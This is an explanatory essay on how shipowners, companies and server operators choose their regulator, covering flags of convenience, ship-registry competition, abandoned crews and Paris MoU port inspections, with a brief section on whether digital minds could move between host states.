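# Choosing one's regulator: flags of convenience, Delaware companies, offshore servers and the mobility of digital minds

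## What does it mean to choose one's regulator?

Many businesses have ties to several states and can often choose which state's law governs them. A shipowner chooses the country in which to register a ship, a company's founders choose the state that charters it, and a website's operator chooses the country where its servers are located. Each choice applies one body of law and excludes others, at least in part. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether this freedom benefits anyone except the people who use it. The same question could one day apply to minds that run on computers, if they could move between machines in different countries.

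The container ship Ever Given, which ran aground in the Suez Canal on 23 March 2021, shows how many states can be connected to one ship. According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report* (2023), a Japanese company owned 90 per cent of the ship and a Panamanian company owned the rest. A Hong Kong firm managed it, all 25 crew members were Indian, and it was sailing from Malaysia to Rotterdam. The Independent reported that week that the operator was Taiwanese. Yet Panama issued the certificate fixing the ship's minimum crew, endorsed the officers' licences and investigated the grounding. It had this authority because the ship was registered there.

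Lawyers call the fact that decides which state's law applies a connecting factor. It may be personal, such as nationality, or territorial, such as a home or the place where an object lies. *Connecting Factors (PIL)* (Siehr, 2012) distinguishes connections that are fixed at the start from those that follow later changes. A person who signs a contract and then moves abroad does not change the law of the contract. But under a 2007 Hague treaty, a person who receives maintenance and settles in a new country comes under that country's maintenance law from the day of the move. Someone can therefore choose a regulator only by controlling a connecting factor that changes the applicable law when it changes.

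A ship's registration is such a factor. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (reproduced in IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions*) lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. The flag state then has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, with few exceptions. The convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state and restricts changes of flag mid-voyage. Many registries still accept owners with no real tie to the country. These are known as open registries, and critics call them flags of convenience.

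### What moves and what stays

Changing a ship's flag changes the law on board and the authority that certifies the ship. The hull, cargo and trade route stay the same, and the owner does not have to move. The price is low. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Fee Schedule* (2026) lists no charge for joining the register and, for ships above 5,000 net tons, an annual fee of $2,305 plus 17 cents a ton. For a ship the size of the Ever Given (99,155 net tons), the annual fee is about $19,160, or less than a dollar for each container it can carry, not including the cost of surveys and lawyers.

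Companies can do something similar through reincorporation, which moves a company's legal home to another state without moving its factories, staff or customers. The new state's law then governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers, under what American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. The labour and environmental rules of the places where the company operates generally still apply. The company pays filing fees and legal costs, and its directors usually need the shareholders' consent.

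Reflagging a ship and reincorporating a company in Delaware are both changes of registration, which change the governing law on paper while assets and operations stay where they are. No filing can change where a server is, so moving one offshore is a physical relocation, a move of the assets, people or machines themselves. The operator has to ship the machine abroad or, far more often, copy the data to a machine already there, though the operator and the users may never move. A small website can rent space on a foreign server for a few dollars a month. A service that needs thousands of specialised chips must find a data centre with enough power to run them, and distance from its users adds delay.

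A move on paper doesn't protect an asset from the state where it is physically located. After salvors freed the Ever Given, Egypt impounded it on 13 April 2021 and sought compensation. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021* recounts that the owners didn't reach an agreement in principle with the canal authority until late June. The ship's Panamanian flag didn't help them, because the ship was in Egyptian waters. Physically moving an asset does take it away from the state it leaves, but it also puts it within reach of the state where it arrives.

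### Lawful choice and evasion

Registering a ship in Panama is legal, and so is forming a Delaware company from an office in California. Forging a ship's papers or lying about where a server is located is evasion. A wide range of conduct falls between the two. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for profitable conduct in this range that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of its examples, the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers responded by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

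Lawmakers can respond by choosing a connecting factor that is harder to move. The EU's AI Act covers systems that providers place on the EU market and systems whose outputs people use there, wherever the provider is based. A firm that moves its office and servers to another continent but keeps its European customers is still subject to the Act. Yew and colleagues still expect firms to look for ways to distance their systems from that market on paper.

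Courts can also look beyond a registration to the owner's actual ties to a country. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), the US Supreme Court noted that American owners in particular were escaping strict shipping laws through foreign registration "eagerly offered by some countries", and that American courts had sometimes held such owners to American law anyway. The Court did not apply American law in that case because the ship, its owner and the injured sailor were all Danish. In *Hellenic Lines Ltd. v. Rhoditis* (1970), it applied American law to the claim of a seaman hurt in New Orleans, although the ship's Greek registration remained valid. The ship belonged to a Greek company, but a Greek citizen living in the United States held more than 95 per cent of the shares, and all the ship's income came from cargo to or from American ports.

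A recent case shows how much a ship's flag still matters. Kholkar Vishveshwar Ganpat, an Indian seaman, caught malaria in Africa in 2017 while working on a Liberian-flagged ship with a Singaporean manager. He spent 76 days in hospital and lost several toes. He sued the manager under American law, arguing that the ship had not taken on enough antimalarial medicine at Savannah, Georgia, before sailing to Gabon. The trial court agreed that American law applied. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Ganpat v. Eastern Pacific Shipping* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Engelhardt.

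American courts weigh eight factors in such cases:

- the place of the wrongful act
- the law of the flag
- the injured worker's nationality or home
- the shipowner's nationality
- the place of the contract
- whether a foreign court is out of reach
- the law of the court hearing the case
- the shipowner's base of operations

Courts weigh the factors connecting a case to each country rather than simply counting them. In ordinary ocean shipping, the flag generally has "cardinal importance" because a ship's location is a matter of chance. The appeals court therefore sent the seaman's injury and contract claims back to be decided under Liberian law. Judge Engelhardt allowed that a flag may not prevail if the owner chose it to avoid stricter rules, but the seaman had not argued that Indian or Singaporean law would have treated him better.

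### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the alternatives in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A believable threat to leave can make a complaint more effective, but exit may also remove the people who would have complained loudest. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers with most reason to protest had switched to the lorries, and the railway could draw on public money when it lost them.

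Applied to shipping, the theory predicts that owners who can change flags will put less effort into reforming the law at home, or will get more from their government by threatening to leave. Sailors are in a weaker position. In *Lauritzen*, supporters of the injured sailor asked the US Supreme Court to extend American law for the benefit of seamen generally, and the Court replied that they should take the argument to Congress. Appealing to Congress is a form of voice, but foreign sailors cannot vote in American elections.

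People who leave a regulator may want a different rule because the current one is too strict, or they may accept the rule but want a faster decision. Registries offer both. The Liberian Registry openly advertises its speed, promising a same-day response, instant registration and filing by email on its *Vessel Registration* page. In Delaware, companies can pay for faster service under the same law. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Fee Schedule* (2026) lists one-hour service at $1,000 per document and two-hour service at $500, on top of the ordinary fee. The Division charges $100 to $200 for same-day filing.

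A fast registry can speed up only its own decisions, so instant registration in Liberia does not shorten a lawsuit in Louisiana. Kholkar fell ill in May 2017 and sued in December 2018. The appeals court did not settle which country's law applied to most of the claims until May 2024, and they had still not gone to trial.

### Competition between states, and who pays for it

Regulatory competition occurs when states adjust their rules, fees or services to attract or keep people who can go elsewhere. TradeWinds reported a small example when Liberia, then the second-largest register, waived several fees, partly to help struggling shipowners and partly to draw more ships. Liberia has since become the largest. allAfrica's *Liberia Retains Crown As World's Largest Shipping Registry* put its fleet at nearly 300 million gross tons in November 2025, and the country's maritime authority publicised its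 lead of close to 45 million over the nearest rival. These figures don't show that the waiver caused the growth, but they do show that Liberia counts ships as a business counts customers. A Delaware limited liability company manages the register on Liberia's behalf, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026).

Two opposed predictions follow from this. One is a race to the bottom, in which competition makes rules worse for the people they are meant to protect. Ship registers earn their fees from shipowners, while crews and coastal towns pay them nothing and have no say in the flag. A state can therefore gain ships by relaxing a safety rule while the harm falls on outsiders, and other states lose ships until they relax theirs. The other prediction is a race to the top, in which competition makes rules better. If a company's founders pick a state whose law lets managers take the company's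 money for themselves, investors who understand this will pay less for the shares, and the founders will get less money. Founders will do better under a law that protects investors, so states will compete to write one.

The two stories share a mechanism but differ in whether the party that chooses the regulator also bears the consequences. If it does, it has reason to choose well. If the consequences fall on someone else, competition rewards the state most willing to ignore them. Not every concession raises this problem. A waived fee costs the state that waives it, and a faster reply to an email may harm nobody, but a lower standard for lifeboats can harm people who didn't choose the ship's flag.

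Real cases are often mixed. The owner of Kholkar's ship chose Liberia, and Kholkar is subject to Liberian law. But he had signed an employment contract in India with a clause applying the law of the flag. A defender of free choice could say that he accepted the flag along with the job, and that sailors will want higher wages to work under a bad flag. That holds only if sailors know how the flag affects them and have other ships to choose from.

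### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which is made by copying the structure of a particular human brain into software. Compute is the chips, power and data centres on which software runs, and the host state is the state where the compute is located. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses a looser definition, under which a system qualifies if it shows enough of certain observable traits, such as steady goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it feels anything. Shiller still describes digital minds as largely hypothetical. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that a move from one computer to another could count as survival for such a mind. Other philosophers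 deny that computation alone can ever produce consciousness. About present AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether they are conscious to some degree. Software can run in another country whether or not it is a mind, so this section does not need to settle whether any of today's systems has one. It matters more who controls the move. If a company owns the software and rents the machines, the company picks the host state.

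## Why do ships fly the flags of states their owners have no tie to?

Shipowners have been choosing their regulators for about a century. Panama opened its register to foreign-owned ships in 1919, according to *Second Registers* (Carlisle, 2009). The Seamen's Act of 1915 regulated hours, pay and food on American ships, set rules for lifeboats and ended the jailing of sailors who deserted. *The Impact of the Flag of Convenience Regime into Shipping Industry* (Pham, 2024) describes how American owners escaped these duties under the Panamanian flag and paid crews on the much lower Japanese wage scale.

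Prohibition gave shipowners another reason to use foreign flags. The first foreign ship on Panama's register, the Belen Quezada, ran illegal alcohol between Canada and the United States. In 1922 two American cruise ships switched to the Panamanian flag to avoid the ban on alcohol aboard, although cheaper crews and lighter inspections were probably the bigger attraction. When Congress barred American ships from the war zone in the eastern Atlantic in 1939, American companies used the Panamanian flag to keep trading with Britain.

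A company founded by Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, set up Liberia's register in 1948 for American shipowners who wanted an alternative to Panama's. An office in New York handled the registrations, and the Liberian government was due a share of the profits. American defence planners counted on being able to take over American-owned ships under the Liberian or Panamanian flag in an emergency. In Carlisle's view, both registers began as second registers for the United States, and Liberia and Panama both depended on the United States. By 1968 Liberia's register had overtaken Britain's as the world's largest.

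Newly independent states and small dependencies also opened registers, among them Cyprus in 1964, Singapore in 1966, Malta in 1973, the Bahamas in 1976 and Vanuatu in 1981. They needed revenue and could, in Carlisle's phrase, "market their sovereignty". Many sold company registrations and banking services alongside the flag. At least 14 more open registers appeared in the two decades after the mid-1980s, and even landlocked Bolivia and Mongolia now have one.

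The older maritime countries lost ships and began to compete. Between 1984 and 1998, eleven of them set up second registers, which let owners keep the flag of their country or one of its dependencies while hiring foreign crews and paying less tax. The Isle of Man's register, opened in 1984 for British owners, charged a single fee of £375 in the mid-1990s and no annual tonnage tax. One consultant found it the cheapest flag for large tankers, yet Panama and Liberia still had far more ships. The Isle of Man insisted on well-maintained ships, so Carlisle concludes that many owners were paying extra for lighter regulation elsewhere. Some may instead have preferred a register that they and their lawyers already knew.

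### The missing definition of a genuine link

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Article 94 requires the state to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, including by keeping a register, having ships surveyed and ensuring that officers are qualified. Neither article defines the link. A state could satisfy the wording by requiring a local owner, a local crew, or perhaps only a local company and regular inspections.

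In the 1950s, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, knew that the phrase "genuine link" was vague but did not think it could be more specific. Its 1956 draft made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. The 1958 treaty that resulted dropped this condition and added a duty on flag states to exercise effective control over their ships, and the present convention follows it. A state that doubts another's control over a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate its own conduct.

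Governments tried again in 1986 with a UN treaty on ship registration. It would have required a flag state either to have an economic stake in the ownership of its ships or to supply some of their crew. The treaty has never reached the threshold for entry into force, which Pham gives as 40 states with more than a quarter of world tonnage.

### How a ship gets its flag

Suppose a Greek family firm buys a bulk carrier and wants it to fly the Liberian flag. The firm would usually start by forming a company whose only asset is the ship. That company becomes the registered owner, while the family, which receives the profits, is the beneficial owner. If another company in a third country owns that one, an outsider may struggle to identify the family.

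A lawyer or agent then applies to the register with proof of ownership and evidence that the previous register has released the ship, since a ship may sail under only one flag. The owner doesn't have to visit Liberia because the register accepts filings by email. The fees, as the Bahamian example showed, are small compared with the price of a ship.

The ship also needs safety certificates. Flag states commonly authorise classification societies, private firms that check ships against technical standards, to do the surveys and issue many of the certificates. The owner normally picks and pays the society, which gives it a commercial reason not to be too strict. Some registers also have their own inspectors, and Liberia had more than 200 in 1982.

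An open register also lets the owner hire crew from almost anywhere, though it sets the minimum number of people on board and decides which foreign officers' licences to accept. In the early 1960s, by contrast, American law required every officer and at least three-quarters of the crew on an American ship to be citizens.

Panama's government runs its own register, while American companies run those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The states earn little from their registers. *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (allAfrica, 2026) cites one researcher's estimate that Liberia's maritime revenue would be about $30 million in 2026. That is less than $5,000 for each of the 6,167 ships on its register. The revenue still matters to the national budget of a poor country, and the owner of a large ship can save far more than $5,000 by choosing the flag.

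### How much of the fleet, and how much money

The table gives the three largest registers. Deadweight tonnage is the weight ships can carry, and gross tonnage measures their internal volume. The January 2025 figures come from the *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and the January 2026 figures come from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026) gives the world total used for the 2026 shares, 2.53 billion deadweight tons. The September figures are from the market researcher Clarksons, as cited by allAfrica.

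| Flag | 1 January 2025, million deadweight tons | 1 January 2026, million deadweight tons | 1 September 2026, million gross tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | 424 (17.4% of world) | 447 (17.7%) | 317.4 |
| Panama | 371 (15.2%) | 350 (13.8%) | 196.0 |
| Marshall Islands | 305 (12.5%) | 318 (12.6%) | 212.7 |

These three states held about 44 per cent of the world's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, and few of the owners live there. Greeks own more shipping than anyone else. At the start of 2025 they controlled 16.4 per cent of world capacity, but only 2.2 per cent flew the Greek flag, because Greek owners had put 88 per cent of their tonnage under foreign flags. Japanese owners had put 84 per cent of theirs under foreign flags, and German owners 89 per cent.

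Panama's fleet shrank by 15 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, which shows how fast owners can leave. Some of the reasons had little to do with cost. After Panama removed operators linked to a Hong Kong company from two canal ports, Chinese authorities began to examine Panamanian ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies required owners to change flag to get finance. Panama had also stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old in 2025, to distance itself from ships that evade sanctions. A register that becomes stricter loses some business, although nobody has separated that effect from the effect of Chinese pressure here.

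Open registers levy little or no tax on shipping income, but lower crew costs have been the main attraction from the start. In the early 1960s, the crew of a 16,500-ton tanker cost about $1,200 a day under the American flag and $280 under a foreign one, a difference of roughly $336,000 a year. Pham reports, without giving a source, that the American line Sea-Land saved up to $3.5 million on each of its foreign-flagged ships in 1999.

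Pham also compares wages. American seamen earned a median of $35,810 in 2009, while Filipino and Chinese able seamen averaged $2,000 to $3,000 in 2006. For chief engineers, the figures were $63,630 for Americans and about $5,500 for Filipinos. The years and surveys differ, so the comparison is rough. For a crew of 25, gaps of this size would come to about $1 million a year. The rest of Sea-Land's saving would have to come from benefits, relief crews, taxes and repairs. An owner whose home country has a second register would save much less by leaving, because that register already allows low-paid foreign crews.

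### Vuillemey's evidence on motive

Shipowners' motives for changing flags include paying lower wages and avoiding safety rules and lawsuits. The economist Guillaume Vuillemey has made the most detailed attempt to find out how much the second motive matters. His *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (2020) follows all 1,715 merchant ships above 50,000 gross tons that were scrapped or sank between 2000 and 2019. The data record each ship's flag, name, registered owner, beneficial owner and operator for every month from launch to the end of its life. The average ship lasted 23 years and had 2.7 flags and 3.3 registered owners.

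Vuillemey finds that the use of flags of convenience rose between 1980 and 2019. The study uses two lists of countries that offer them. The narrower list, of 35 countries, comes from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union federation that campaigns against such flags. The broader list adds 15 other countries with open registers. The share of world shipping capacity under these flags rose from 30.4 to 55.1 per cent by the narrower list and from 42.2 to 75.4 per cent by the broader one. Among container ships, the share by the broader list rose from 19.6 to 82.3 per cent.

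Owners switching their ships to flags of convenience explains part, but not all, of the rise. Vuillemey compared each ship and each owner with itself over time, and found that a ship was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly a flag of convenience in the 2010s than before 1990. This comparison excludes any rise that would occur without owners changing flags, for example if Norwegian firms shrank while firms that had always used Panama grew.

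#### One-ship companies

A second dataset covers the 29,691 ships above 10,000 gross tons in service on 8 September 2020. About 90 per cent of their registered owners held a single ship. If such a ship causes an oil spill that costs more than the ship is worth, victims can normally claim only against a company with no other assets, so the group's other ships are protected from the claim.

Several patterns suggest that groups want this protection. Groups were more likely to put a ship in a separate company as their fleets grew and they had more to lose. Vuillemey also compared ships that belonged to the same group in the same month, and found that larger, older and single-hulled ships were more often held in separate companies. Such ships can be expected to have costlier or more frequent accidents. But lenders also like one-ship companies, because they keep one ship's debts separate from another's,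 so the data can't show whether groups set them up to avoid paying accident victims or to satisfy banks.

Vuillemey then studied ships that port inspectors had detained for serious defects, since a detention warns the owner of possible claims. Over the three months after a detention, the chance of a new registered owner rose by 1.7 percentage points and the chance of a new beneficial owner by 1.0 point. An ordinary sale usually changes both, so only the 0.7-point difference suggests that groups were moving ships among their own companies. That difference is about as large as the standard error of each estimate, so it is weak evidence.

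#### Convenient flags

If owners use these flags to cut costs, they should switch to them more often when money is short. Vuillemey found more switching when freight rates were low, and the result was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. A second test used shipwrecks, whose timing is largely random. In the three months after a company lost one ship, its other ships were 0.5 percentage points more likely to move to a flag on the ITF's list. That result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it disappears with the broader list.

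Both tests are about saving money, but neither separates savings on wages, taxes and safety. Vuillemey therefore also counted how many international maritime conventions each flag state had ratified, and found that as ships aged, they tended to move to states that had ratified fewer. States that had ratified few conventions on one subject had usually ratified few on the others, so it is hard to tell which rules the owners were avoiding. The count also uses ratifications as of August 2020, even for flags that a ship had left decades earlier, and a state can ratify a convention without enforcing it.

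#### Last-voyage flags

Most large ships end up on a beach in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers cut them up by hand. Several workers die each year, and toxic waste runs into the sea. An owner who doesn't want to be seen scrapping a ship this way can sell it to a dealer known as a cash buyer, who gives it a new name and flag for its final weeks and sends it to the beach.

Vuillemey defines a last-voyage flag as one that a ship adopts in the three months before it reaches the breakers. Of the 1,674 scrapped ships, 504 adopted one. The share was 4.9 per cent in 2000 and zero in 2005, then rose to 63.6 per cent in 2018 before falling to 55.2 per cent in 2019. Palau, a Pacific state with fewer than 20,000 people, supplied 59.5 per cent of the last-voyage flags in 2019. Its register held 0.3 per cent of world shipping capacity at the start of 2025, according to UNCTAD.

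EU law gives owners a clear reason to change a ship's flag before scrapping it. Since 31 December 2018, large commercial ships under the flag of an EU member state have had to be recycled at approved yards. The rule depends on the ship's flag, so an owner can avoid it by switching to a non-EU flag before the last voyage. This practice was already common before the rule took effect, which suggests that reputation and pressure from campaigners mattered too.

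The evidence on motive is strongest for last-voyage flags. A ship with a few weeks left can save little on wages or taxes, and these flags had poor inspection records. Inspectors in Europe and Canada detained ships under the average flag in 6 per cent of inspections. The final change of flag raised the flag's detention rate by 8 to 10 percentage points more for ships that took a last-voyage flag than for other ships. But a ship that changes hands needs a new registration anyway. Some original owners may have wanted only the best price for the steel and left the choice of flag to the dealer, though the result is the same for the people on the beach.

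### Abandoned crews

In some cases the owner stops paying and disappears. The Maritime Labour Convention treats a crew as abandoned if, among other things, the owner has not paid wages for at least two months. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, the worst year on record, according to The Week's *More than 1000 Indian seafarers abandoned in 2025* (2026). Indians were the largest group, with 1,125, followed by 539 Filipinos and 309 Syrians. These crews were owed $25.8 million, and the ITF recovered $16.5 million of it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer abandonment is in crisis says ITF calling it a disgrace*.

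Of the 410 ships, 337 (82 per cent) flew flags on the ITF's list of flags of convenience. The ITF estimates that about 30 per cent of the world's merchant ships fly such flags. Elsewhere it says that more than half of the fleet does, which is close to Vuillemey's figure for tonnage. By either estimate, flags of convenience are heavily over-represented among the 410 ships.

The union is a campaigner as well as the main source of the numbers. It reported 400 of the 410 cases to the official database that two UN agencies keep, according to Nautilus Federation's *ITF warns seafarer abandonment has reached record levels* (2026). Better reporting could explain part of the increase over the years, but it is less likely to explain the difference between flags, unless crews under national flags seldom turn to the union.

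Panama had the most abandonment cases in 2025, with 68, up from 43 the year before. It also has one of the largest fleets, so the rate is more informative. About 8 in every 1,000 Panamanian ships were abandoned that year, based on UNCTAD's count of ships at the start of 2025. That is roughly twice the world average. IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* gives Palau 37 cases in 2024, or about 65 for every 1,000 ships, compared with 5 per 1,000 for Panama that year. Tanzania had 30 cases and Comoros 29. The flag was unknown in another 46 cases in 2025, so those crews could not tell which state to ask for help.

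### What the large registers say in reply

The large open registers object to being grouped with Palau and Comoros, and there is evidence to support them. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, grades flag states on 19 criteria, including their inspection records and the conventions they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, which puts them level with Japan and Greece. Liberia is also on the "white lists" of the port inspection systems covering Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to Lloyd's List. Its ships are 12.6 years old on average, compared with 19.5 for Panama's.

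This record fits poorly with the simplest version of a race to the bottom, in which the laxest flag would attract the most ships. Owners of new and expensive ships want a flag that port inspectors trust, because a detained ship earns nothing. Most of the registers with the worst standards are small, and they take old ships that the large registers prefer not to accept. In 2018 and 2019, more than half of the large ships sent for scrapping arrived at the yard under the flag of Palau or Comoros.

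A good inspection record addresses only some of the critics' objections, though, because it covers the condition of the ship and its equipment on the day of the visit. A well-kept ship can still belong to a company with no other assets, and its crew can still earn a fraction of what the owner's compatriots would. Panama passed the shipowners' test in the same season that it had the most abandonments of any flag.

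### Who chooses and who pays

The owner alone chooses the flag, but other people can benefit from the choice. Cheaper shipping lowers the price of traded goods. Filipino and Indian sailors hold jobs that crew nationality rules in richer countries would have reserved for local people, and their wages may compare well with those at home. But 6,223 people were abandoned in 2025, which suggests that many sailors lack the knowledge or the other job offers they would need to refuse a bad ship.

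People on shore have no chance to refuse the risks these ships pose. Liberian-flagged tankers caused major oil spills off Britain in 1967 and off France in 1978. In 1999 the Maltese-flagged Erika sank in the Bay of Biscay and polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast. The owner of another ship, the Rhosus, abandoned it in Beirut with a dangerous cargo, which exploded in the port in 2020 and killed at least 218 people.

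Compulsory insurance now covers part of the damage from oil spills, and courts sometimes look past the registered owner. In the Erika case, French judges held responsible both the ship's operator and Total, the oil company that had chartered it, which was rich and easy to find. Without a charterer like that, victims may be able to pursue only the insurer and a one-ship company that has little of value left once its ship has sunk.

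## How have other states limited what a convenient flag can buy?

A shipowner can pick almost any flag, but the ship still has to load and unload in ports, where it is usually on another state's territory. That state can inspect the ship whatever flag it flies. Inspectors check it against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, and can detain it until the owner repairs any serious defects. The Paris MoU (2026) describes this practice, called port state control, as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed to.

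The Paris MoU (Memorandum of Understanding) is an agreement among 27 countries, all European except Canada, to coordinate their inspections and share the results. Fourteen countries started it in 1982. If only one port were strict, bad ships might just use the next harbour along the coast, so it helps if neighbours act together. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

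According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found defects during 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times. They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports, a penalty they can impose after repeated detentions.

### How a flag's record changes its inspections

Until 2011, each member tried to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. The members now aim between them to inspect every ship that visits the region, and they inspect risky ships more often. The UK P&I Club, an insurer, explains the new system in its circular *New Inspection Regime* (2010).

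A shared database sorts ships into high, standard and low risk. A Paris MoU presentation lists the points that count against a ship:

- 2 points if it is a tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship
- 1 point if it is more than 12 years old
- 1 or 2 points if its flag is on the black list
- 2 points if the company that runs it has a poor record
- 1 point if its classification society has a poor record
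- 1 point for two or more detentions in the past three years

A ship with five points is high-risk. A low-risk ship must have a flag on the white list and, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a company and classification society that both have high ratings. It must also have had at least one inspection in the past three years, with no detentions and no more than five defects each time. All other ships are standard. Under a 2009 EU directive, a high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one, a standard ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36 months.

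The black and white lists come from a formula in the Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026). It takes a flag's inspections over three years, N, and treats detentions in 7 per cent of them as acceptable. It then allows a margin for chance:

margin = 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed 7 per cent of its inspections by more than a set margin, and on the white list if they fall below 7 per cent by more than that margin. The rest are grey. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so 7 per cent is 401 and the margin is 32. Panama needed fewer than 369 detentions for the white list and had 338. The margin is proportionally wider for flags with few inspections, so Tunisia is grey despite a detention rate of 16 per cent, from 5 detentions in 31 inspections.

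The Paris MoU's current lists took effect on 1 July 2026 and have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The table shows how the same ship would be treated under four of these flags. The ship is a 15-year-old oil tanker with a highly rated company and classification society and a clean record. It gets 3 points for its type and age under any flag.

| Flag | Detentions / inspections, 2023–2025 | List | Tanker's points | Risk profile | Next inspection due after |
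| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | 276 / 6,319 (4.4%) | White | 3 | Low | 36 months |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 19 / 245 (7.8%) | Grey | 3 | Standard | 12 months |
| Palau | 60 / 517 (11.6%) | Black, medium risk | 4 | Standard | 12 months |
| Comoros | 59 / 254 (23.2%) | Black, very high risk | 5 | High | 6 months |

An owner who switched this tanker's flag from Liberia to Comoros would face inspections six times as often, although the ship itself had not changed. Each would be an expanded inspection, which the Paris MoU's *New Inspection Regime* requires for tankers more than 12 years old.

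The 7 per cent yardstick is lenient. Inspectors detained ships in only about 4 per cent of inspections over the three years, yet Panama is on the white list with a rate of 5.9 per cent. The members plan to introduce a new method for rating flags in July 2027.

### The labour convention's clause on outsiders

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, rest, food, cabins and the payment of wages. Its "no more favourable treatment" clause forbids states that have ratified it from treating ships from non-ratifying states any better than ships from ratifying ones. If inspectors could hold ships only to treaties their flag states had ratified, port inspections would do little about states that had never accepted the rules. Older treaties on safety and pollution work the same way as the convention.

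In practice, ships from non-ratifying states may face closer inspection. A large ship from a ratifying state carries a labour certificate, which inspectors normally accept unless they see signs of trouble. A ship from a non-ratifying state has no such certificate, so inspectors have to check conditions on board themselves. The clause reduces what an owner can gain by moving a ship's registration to a state that has ratified fewer conventions, as Vuillemey observed owners doing, at least if the ship calls at ports in ratifying states.

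It does not remove the largest saving, which is on wages, because the convention only recommends a minimum wage. It also does not help when a state ratifies the convention and then neglects it. Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* named Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau and St Kitts and Nevis as the worst flags for abandoned crews. Four of the five are parties to the convention, which requires them to ensure that insurance or another guarantee covers unpaid wages and the journey home.

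Inspectors have trouble telling in advance which owners will stop paying their crews. For three months in 2024, Paris MoU members paid special attention to wages and employment contracts, and they detained only 30 of 3,863 ships over them. The Paris MoU took this as a sign of good compliance, but an owner can have the contracts in order on the day of the inspection and stop paying the crew a month later.

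### Did the open registers improve?

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that many open registers moved to middling standards once ports and markets shut out ships under poor flags. Ports could detain these ships, and unionized dockworkers could refuse to handle a ship until its owner signed an agreement with the International Transport Workers' Federation. On this account, registers compete by being cheap and undemanding, but only to the point where owners start to lose access to ports and markets because of the flag.

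Recent detention rates in the Paris region are consistent with the description "middling". The Bahamas (2.5 per cent), Malta (2.8) and Cyprus (3.0) are close to Britain (2.7) and Greece (2.8). The Marshall Islands (3.2) and Liberia (4.4) have somewhat higher rates, and all of these are well above those of Norway and Denmark (1.3). Inspectors choose ships partly by flag, so the samples are not random, and recent rates alone don't show how much the registers have changed.

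Panama offers better evidence that registers respond to the list. It had dropped off the white list and returned in July 2026, after what The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* describes as an effort to purge the register. Panamanian ships can now qualify as low-risk, which matters commercially. Even a register in good standing may react to a small fall in its ranking. The Faroe Islands fell seven places but stayed on the white list, and the Faroese Maritime Authority announced in *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (2026) that it had increased its own inspections.

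The worst flags are harder to reconcile with DeSombre's finding. The black list had 10 flags in 2014, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015), and has 10 today, though it was longer in between, with 14 flags in Xinde Marine News' *Paris MOU–2018 performance lists for Flag states ROs* (2019). Inspectors detained Cameroonian ships in 32 per cent of inspections and Tanzanian ships in 29 per cent. Owners who can't or don't want to join a better register evidently still find one that will accept their ships.

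A flag's record can also vary by region. Sierra Leone's ships had a detention rate of 5.8 per cent in the Paris region, where the flag is rated grey. In the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*, which covers the Asia-Pacific, their detention rate was 13.6 per cent over nearly 1,200 inspections, and the flag is in the lowest group.

Across all flags, the Paris detention rate rose from 2.99 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any one kind of defect. The rate had been about 3.9 per cent in 2016, so much of the rise was a return to its earlier level. The rate under the Black Sea agreement rose more sharply, reaching 6.78 per cent in 2025, its highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

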